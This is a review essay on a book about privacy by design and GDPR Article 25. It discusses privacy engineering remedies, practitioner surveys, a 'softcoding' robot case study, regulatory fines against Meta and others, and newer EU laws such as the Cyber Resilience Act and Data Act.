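Choices in one phase can cause trouble in another. The random number protects Alice if a thief copies the readings, but staff need the list that links numbers to names when she asks them to delete her data. If the startup destroys the list early, her readings become harder to trace to her, but also harder to find and delete. The GDPR doesn't oblige a company to keep identifying details just to answer such requests, so the designer has to decide whether to keep the list. A team that finishes one phase before considering the next could easily make that decision by accident.

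### Obstacles, remedies and the form of regulation

Chapter 10 begins with four groups of obstacles. The first combines cost with interoperability, which is the ability of products from different makers to work together. If Alice's band encrypts readings in a way that her doctor's software can't open, she may prefer a less private band. The second is usability and design, which matter because people ignore settings they can't find. The third is the weakness of anonymity, and the fourth is the difficulty of erasing and controlling data once they have spread to other companies.

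The main remedy is a set of privacy engineering guidelines, which Tamò-Larrieux divides into four tasks:

1. Define the strategies and goals.
2. Prioritise the goals and decide who is responsible for them.
3. Evaluate and manage the risks of privacy infringements.
4. Define the relevant technologies.

Technology comes last, which should keep a team from starting with a list of tools. In the second task, someone has to decide between goals that conflict, as they do over the list of names.

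She also discusses educating developers and individuals, and new privacy professionals. Studies of software engineers reviewed by Klymenko, Kosenkov and colleagues support the case for both education and new professionals. They found that engineers can spot ambiguities in regulations but need legal expertise to resolve them, and that they are poorly equipped to follow cross-references between laws. In another of these studies, most engineers seemed to believe that privacy compliance was not their responsibility. Teaching them more law would not by itself change that, so someone needs to be made responsible for compliance.

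Chapter 8 advises policymakers to consider how regulation acts and to choose its form deliberately. Tamò-Larrieux's three case studies show different forms. Radio tags had a European recommendation and technical standards, while smart meters had non-binding frameworks in addition to legislation. For wearables, she describes a "wait-and-see approach" that simply applied existing data protection law. Alice's startup therefore has less specific guidance than an electricity company, although it may hold more data about Alice's health.

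Choosing between a statute and a technical standard involves a trade-off. A statute binds everyone it covers but, like Article 25, tends to stay general. A technical standard can specify how to encrypt a pulse reading, but companies may be free to ignore it, and industry engineers may have written it to suit their own products. Companies also need an incentive to follow guidance, however good it is, and Bygrave counts the lack of incentives among Article 25's flaws.

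### When engineers and lawyers use the same word

Pohle argues that engineers often define "privacy" and "anonymity" precisely among themselves, but don't tell lawyers or the public that they have changed the meaning. This complicates any attempt to match legal principles with tools, because a principle and a tool may seem to match only because both are described with the same word.

One of Tamò-Larrieux's examples is that research on anonymising statistics considers only outside attackers, whereas data protection law also treats the organisation holding the data as a potential attacker. A startup that tracks Alice's sleep might publish statistics that no outsider can trace to her and call them anonymous, even though its own staff can still look up her readings.

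Another example is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that a result barely changes whether or not any one person's data are included. Drawing on work by Julian Hölzel, Pohle objects that differential privacy guards against true identification but not false identification. For example, an insurer might wrongly conclude from noisy figures that Alice has a heart condition. The GDPR covers false as well as true information about people, since otherwise its right to have errors corrected would be pointless.

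The third example affects the sleep score. Calculating it on Alice's phone usefully reduces what the startup can see, but doesn't automatically free the startup from the GDPR. The startup may still be the controller if it decides what the software on her phone does with her data, although some scholars assume that the law doesn't apply if personal data never leave the user's device.

Engineers have also sometimes chosen the wrong law. For more than a decade, European projects took their legal requirements from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, although directives are addressed to member states and companies had to follow the national laws that implemented them. Other designers start from general American or international principles and market the result as compliant with every privacy law. Pohle adds that many designs don't disclose which requirements they implement, so a company can't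 tell whether a design would help it comply.

The book can answer this criticism fairly well, because it compares how the two disciplines define the problem before it matches their solutions, and it has a category for aims that differ. Pohle doesn't oppose matching in principle. His programme has five steps: admit that the concepts are contested, translate legal requirements for engineers, establish which requirements each technology meets, map the whole field, and use the map to find gaps. Tamò-Larrieux's comparison contributes mainly to the first, second and fourth.

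The four broad classes are too coarse for the third step. "Anonymity" covers both randomisation and generalisation, but whether either makes data legally anonymous depends on who holds the data and what else that person knows. A useful entry would have to be as specific as "hides a customer among 20 others from an outsider who knows her age and postcode". Pohle assigns this work to engineers and would prefer proof, for example through certification. Without it, the name "anonymity" could lead a developer to believe that generalised data are always exempt from the GDPR.

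### What practitioners report

Two papers led by researchers at the Technical University of Munich offer evidence on whether the book's remedies fit the problems people have at work. In the first, Klymenko, Kosenkov and colleagues interviewed 16 privacy professionals and found no clear shared understanding of "technical measures". Lawyers and engineers often worked separately, and most interviewees wanted more collaboration.

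For *Identifying Practical Challenges in the Implementation of Technical Measures for Data Privacy*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2023) apparently used the same interviews, nine with people on the legal side and seven with people on the technical side. They identified 33 challenges: eight in the interaction between the two sides, ten in the technologies, eight in organisations and seven general ones. They then turned the challenges into statements for a survey, which received 25 responses. The table matches some of these statements with the book's remedies. The matching is an interpretation, and the totals vary because not everybody rated every statement.

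| Remedy in the book | Statement in the survey, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|---:|
| Guidelines | It is unclear how privacy technologies relate to regulations | 6 of 20 |
| Guidelines | No solid technical framework for compliance exists | 10 of 23 |
| Education | Each side lacks knowledge of the other's field | 16 of 23 |
| Education | People need better education on privacy technologies | 18 of 21 |
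| Education | Technologies exist, but awareness of them is lacking | 17 of 23 |
| New professionals | Compliance programmes lack interdisciplinary teams | 17 of 23 |
| New professionals | Organisations should focus more on privacy engineering | 19 of 23 |

The survey supports the concerns about education and new professionals well. Surprisingly, it gives the weakest support to the problem closest to the book's central project, the missing link between technologies and legal rules. Six people agreed that the relation was unclear, and eight disagreed. Klymenko and colleagues still read the survey as supporting the need for a technical framework, which is generous when fewer than half of those who answered agreed. Support may be weak because experienced professionals know roughly which tool serves which rule, and struggle more to get colleagues to understand and use it.

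The survey is too small to settle this. The first paper's team found its interviewees through personal contacts, earlier contact lists, LinkedIn searches and referrals. People who work on privacy also have an interest in saying that privacy engineering deserves more attention. Respondents were mostly asked whether they agreed with statements describing a problem, which can inflate the results. Also, 76% of respondents worked in organisations with more than 200 employees, so the survey provides little evidence about a startup like the one that sells Alice her band.

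The three remedies would do little about several challenges. Sixteen of 21 respondents agreed that using privacy technologies depends heavily on a company's resources, and 19 of 23 agreed that office politics may affect how far an organisation pursues sound technical measures. The book recognises cost as an obstacle, but guidelines, courses and specialists also cost money. They could add to the bureaucracy that 11 of 23 respondents considered excessive. Fifteen of 23 agreed that a company can often make a case for compliance without truly protecting privacy. This would remain possible even if its engineers and lawyers understood each other perfectly.

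## Reception, later law and the author's own revision

Suwannakit (2019) reviewed the book in *International Data Privacy Law*, under the title *Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, Designing for Privacy and its Legal Framework*. Dewitte later cited the book on the 1995 Directive.

In privacy engineering, *Breaking Down Privacy by Design* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2024) attempts something close to the book's seventh chapter. It matches privacy-enhancing technologies with the principles of privacy by design, rather than those of the GDPR. Privacy professionals checked the result in several rounds and confirmed that it was accurate and useful. A company that wants to know which tools serve the GDPR's storage limitation principle would still need a map like the one in the book.

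Tamò-Larrieux herself has made more use of the book. Her 2021 article with colleagues on "softcoding" cites it three times, to say that Article 25 is a "hollow norm", that engineers end up carrying out a duty that binds controllers, and that legal and technical aims fit closely together in security. The last point supports counting security among the "parallel" aims of chapter 8. The article also discusses how much of the law a machine can apply by itself, which matters a good deal for the book's project.

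### The objection to hardcoding

Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes, two Dutch scholars of law and technology, raised this question in 2014, when the GDPR was still a draft. In *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded*, they argued against the most ambitious reading of the design duty, on which software would contain and enforce the rules of data protection. The rules are vague, conflict with each other, and depend on circumstances that a programmer can't foresee. For instance, somebody has to turn "no longer than is necessary" into a number of days, and no number is right for every case. Koops and Leenes concluded that privacy by design should focus on the mindset of the people who build and run systems, instead of trying to make violations technically impossible.

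This objection weakens the book less than the title suggests, because most of the tools it classifies don't interpret any law. Masks on smart meter readings hide a household's consumption, and encryption protects the data on a fitness band, whether or not anybody has translated the GDPR into code. The objection applies when a device has to make a legal decision, such as whether it may photograph the child in front of it.

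### A robot in the family home

Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues chose that kind of device for their case study, a fictional prototype of a toy robot that helps young children learn. It roams the home, takes a picture every few seconds and looks for faces it can match. When it recognises a child, it stops and does something educational, such as playing a sing-along song chosen for the child's age and interests.

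The Article 25 duty would be heavy here under the factors the article lists, because the robot continuously photographs children at home.

To adapt to the law while it is running, such a robot needs four things:

1. a general description of the legal concepts, such as parental consent, in a form that software can process
2. a way to collect the relevant facts, such as the child's age and the country the robot is in
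3. criteria for applying the concepts to the facts
4. the ability to change its behaviour accordingly, for instance by asking for consent again after the family moves abroad

Lawyers and computer scientists worked through the robot's data flows together and repeatedly revised them. They sorted the problems they met into eight groups:

1. Code needs definite answers where the law gives none. The GDPR doesn't rank its legal grounds, but a program has to try them in some order. The article sketches one that starts with legal obligations and ends with consent, and concedes that it is highly controversial. A wrong choice can be costly. The Greek regulator fined PwC €150,000 for asking its employees for consent when a different legal ground covered the processing.
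2. Principles conflict. The company should hold little data about a child, but it must be able to prove that a parent consented. A parent's consent also stops being valid once the child is old enough to decide, so the company will probably store a date of birth as well.
3. Some rules call for weighing interests. The robot has to scan a face to find out whether that person has agreed to face scanning. European regulators have suggested that a company may have a legitimate interest in such a check if it deletes the data immediately, but it still has to consider what people could reasonably expect.
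4. Legal terms resist general definitions. Recognising children of every ethnicity equally well would not be enough for fairness in European law, which depends on context. Tamò-Larrieux and her co-authors think it likely that no system will ever fully satisfy it.
5. Requirements are connected. A "delete" button on a parent's dashboard has to set off the right action behind it. Deleting the photos used to train a face recognition system is feasible, but in 2021 there was no generally usable way to remove what the system had learned from them.
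6. The necessary information is often not machine-readable. If another company analyses the pictures, the robot's software must find out in which country this happens, whether the EU considers protection there adequate and, if not, which contract or certificate fills the gap.
7. Risk is hard to assess automatically. Even for security, it depends on how sensitive the data are and on future methods of breaking encryption.
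8. Very strict protection can make a smart product less smart. A robot that never sends diagnostic data can't warn its maker of a fault, and in the extreme case nobody can easily restore a forgotten password.

The eighth problem also affects whether the GDPR applies at all. If the robot processed each picture for a moment and stored nothing, its maker might argue that it doesn't. The French regulator has accepted something similar for phones, where using fingerprint data can count as household activity if the data stay encrypted and sealed inside the owner's device. So a designer who minimises data as far as possible may fall outside the GDPR, even though the GDPR requires data minimisation. That seems fine if the device is sealed, but the article warns that a learning system still retains what it has derived from the pictures.

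### What softcoding adds

The article proposes taking the legal settings out of the program. In a hardcoded robot, the rule "ask a parent if the child is under 15" is part of the compiled software, where hardly anyone can see it. A softcoded robot loads the age limit from a public document that both people and machines can read. When the family moves from France to Belgium, the robot looks up the lower Belgian limit, and its program stays the same. A new encryption standard or court decision could reach the robot in the same way once somebody updates the document.

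Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues overstate their case when they say that a hardcoded product would have to be returned for new software whenever the law changed, since many connected products can install updates over the internet. Their better argument is that a parent or a judge could read the rule the robot follows and dispute it, and a parent could also change it.

They attach moral weight to that last possibility. Their example comes from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who imagines a car that stops by itself at every red light. This thwarts a driver who wants to run somebody over, but also a Good Samaritan rushing to help in an emergency. With softcoding, the car would obey the light by default, but the driver could override that default. People could also write and share alternative rules, so that technology would nudge them towards compliance without taking away their freedom to disobey.

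The argument works well for traffic lights but transfers awkwardly to data protection. Traffic rules restrain the driver, whereas data protection law restrains the company, mostly for the benefit of the people whose data it uses. If a parent loads a looser set of rules into the robot, a neighbour's child who has come to play may lose protection. The article suggests putting a QR code on the robot's body that leads visitors to information about how the robot handles their data. Visitors who are old enough can scan the code, but it doesn't give them a say in the settings.

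Someone also has to write the public rules. New Zealand has shown that simple law can be written as code. A government team rewrote the Rates Rebate Act, which gives low-income homeowners money back on their property tax, first as structured text and then as a Python program. The team found that the method suits rules that turn on facts and prescribe a process that officials repeat many times. Such rules include age limits and lists of approved countries, but not requirements that something be "fair" or "necessary". Researchers have spent decades building formal vocabularies for law, but according to the article nobody has yet used the main ones at scale. A complete formal version of the GDPR was not feasible when the article appeared.

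Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues acknowledge that softcoding doesn't resolve the vagueness or conflicts included in their list of eight problems, but say it makes the answers easier to see and correct. They also expect that companies won't promote open-source legal code voluntarily. The article reports no trial in which parents or judges tried to read or change the robot's rules, so the claim that ordinary people would benefit remains untested.

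The article keeps the book's diagnosis of Article 25 and its call for lawyers and engineers to work together. It calls the book's new privacy professionals "transdisciplinary experts" and says they should be able to deal with conflicts between values. It is less confident about translating law into technology. Three years after the book, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues call encoding data protection "an imperfect remedy", and they make a more specific request of regulators, asking them to publish suitable parts of the law as data that software can use. The article also moves some decisions from the design stage to the moment of use, so a developer who plans the right setting for each phase of the book's life cycle would also plan for that setting to change.

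### Guidelines and fines

Regulators have since filled in some of what Article 25 leaves open. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted the final version of its guidelines on the article in October 2020. The central test is whether the measures work, and the controller has to be able to show this for its own processing, for example with figures on complaints or on how fast it answers requests. No particular technology is required. The guidelines give design advice and examples for each data protection principle, much as chapter 7 of the book does, but in less technical detail. An industry code of conduct can help a company choose its measures, but the company must still check that they suit its own case.

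According to *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025), the words "state of the art" limit the flexibility in Article 25 even when cost is considered, because measures should not be outdated or otherwise insecure.

The fines have become very large. In November 2022, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million for breaching the duties of data protection by design and by default. Facebook and Instagram had features that let users find people they knew by phone number. Outsiders used such features, which were working as designed, to look up huge quantities of numbers and collect the matching profiles without breaking into anything. The details of some 533 million users later appeared online.

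In December 2024 the same authority fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 data breach. Facebook's "View As" feature let users see their own profile as another person would. When used with a video-uploading tool, it could produce a digital key to that person's account. Attackers used the flaw to get into about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe. Of the total fine, €130 million was for violating the by-design duty, €110 million for violating the by-default duty, and the rest for shortcomings in reporting and documenting the breach.

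Bygrave had expected the general wording of paragraph 1 to make tough penalties hard to impose, but the fines in both decisions were large. The decisions came years after the harm, though, so they are weak evidence that Article 25 changes designs in advance. Meta also writes its own software, so its fines don't show what happens to a company that buys a badly designed component from another company.

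Decisions about contractors are more informative for that situation. In 2020, the Italian regulator fined the telephone company Wind Tre nearly €17 million in a case about unlawful marketing. Wind Tre had disowned campaigns that its subcontractors ran in its interest, and the regulator faulted it for failing to control its chain of partners. Spain's regulator fined Vodafone for not ensuring that a processor had and maintained adequate measures, and Poland's expects controllers to audit their processors regularly. The GDPR's drafters seem to have counted on this "upstream" pressure, which reaches firms that process data for the controller but not those that only sell it a sensor.

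### Duties for manufacturers

Two newer EU laws close part of the gap left by Recital 78, because they bind manufacturers directly while the recital only encourages them. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a network. It is a security law, but several of its requirements would fit easily into the book. Products must have secure default settings, protect the confidentiality of data, and let users permanently delete their data and settings. They may process only the data, personal or not, that their intended purpose requires. This makes data minimisation the manufacturer's duty, even if the manufacturer never sees the data. Manufacturers must also normally deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, which matters for equipment that stays in use for a decade.

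The act's list of "important" products includes health-tracking wearables and connected toys that can talk or film. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they follow recognised standards. Duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents began in September 2026, and the act as adopted applies in full from December 2027.

By contrast, the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users a right to the data their connected products generate and lets them have it sent to another company. Products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed so that users can access this data by default, easily, securely and free of charge, and directly from the product where that is relevant and feasible. In the book's terms, these rules mainly concern autonomy and transparency. They could make it much easier for the owner of a fitness band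 to take years of readings to a competitor.

The Data Act could also create a new way for data to leak within a household. The person with the thermostat account may ask for records that show when a flatmate was at home. The GDPR takes precedence if the two laws conflict, and the manufacturer may hand over another person's data only on a valid legal basis. But applying that rule requires designing an access function that can tell the flatmates apart, and a thermostat usually can't. The Data Act also largely exempts products made by small firms, so the imaginary startup in the book's ninth chapter might not have to offer this access, although it would have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

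Neither law makes a manufacturer a controller or subjects it to Article 25. A component can meet every security requirement and still be a poor choice for a controller that needs, for example, to erase one customer's records without affecting the others.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

For years the EU changed the GDPR only to correct errors, mainly of language and translation. The first proposal to amend it, in May 2025, was minor and would extend some relief for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a broader package to simplify the EU's digital laws. One of its changes to the GDPR would specify that information isn't personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. This is close to the EU Court of Justice's reasoning in the case about Deloitte and the coded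 comments. A separate regulation on enforcement procedure followed in December.

*If it ain't broke, don't fix it?*, edited by Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues and published in January 2026, marks the GDPR's tenth anniversary with ten short essays, each on one provision that its author would rewrite. One of the ten provisions is Article 25, on data protection by design, and Dewitte is among the contributors. The collection also includes the provisions on data security and impact assessments, which the same controller has to apply to the same product. The editors reject the official language of simplification and competitiveness. They consider the GDPR a solid law with minor weaknesses and hold that no improvement may reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

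Arian Birth's proposal in another of the essays would also affect design. Birth wants the GDPR's conditions for consent to include an idea from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. A company that asks for more data than its service needs would have to offer a less personalised version to people who refuse. That version could be worse only where the missing data make this technically unavoidable. The maker of a sleep tracker would therefore have to build and maintain a version that works properly for customers who refuse.
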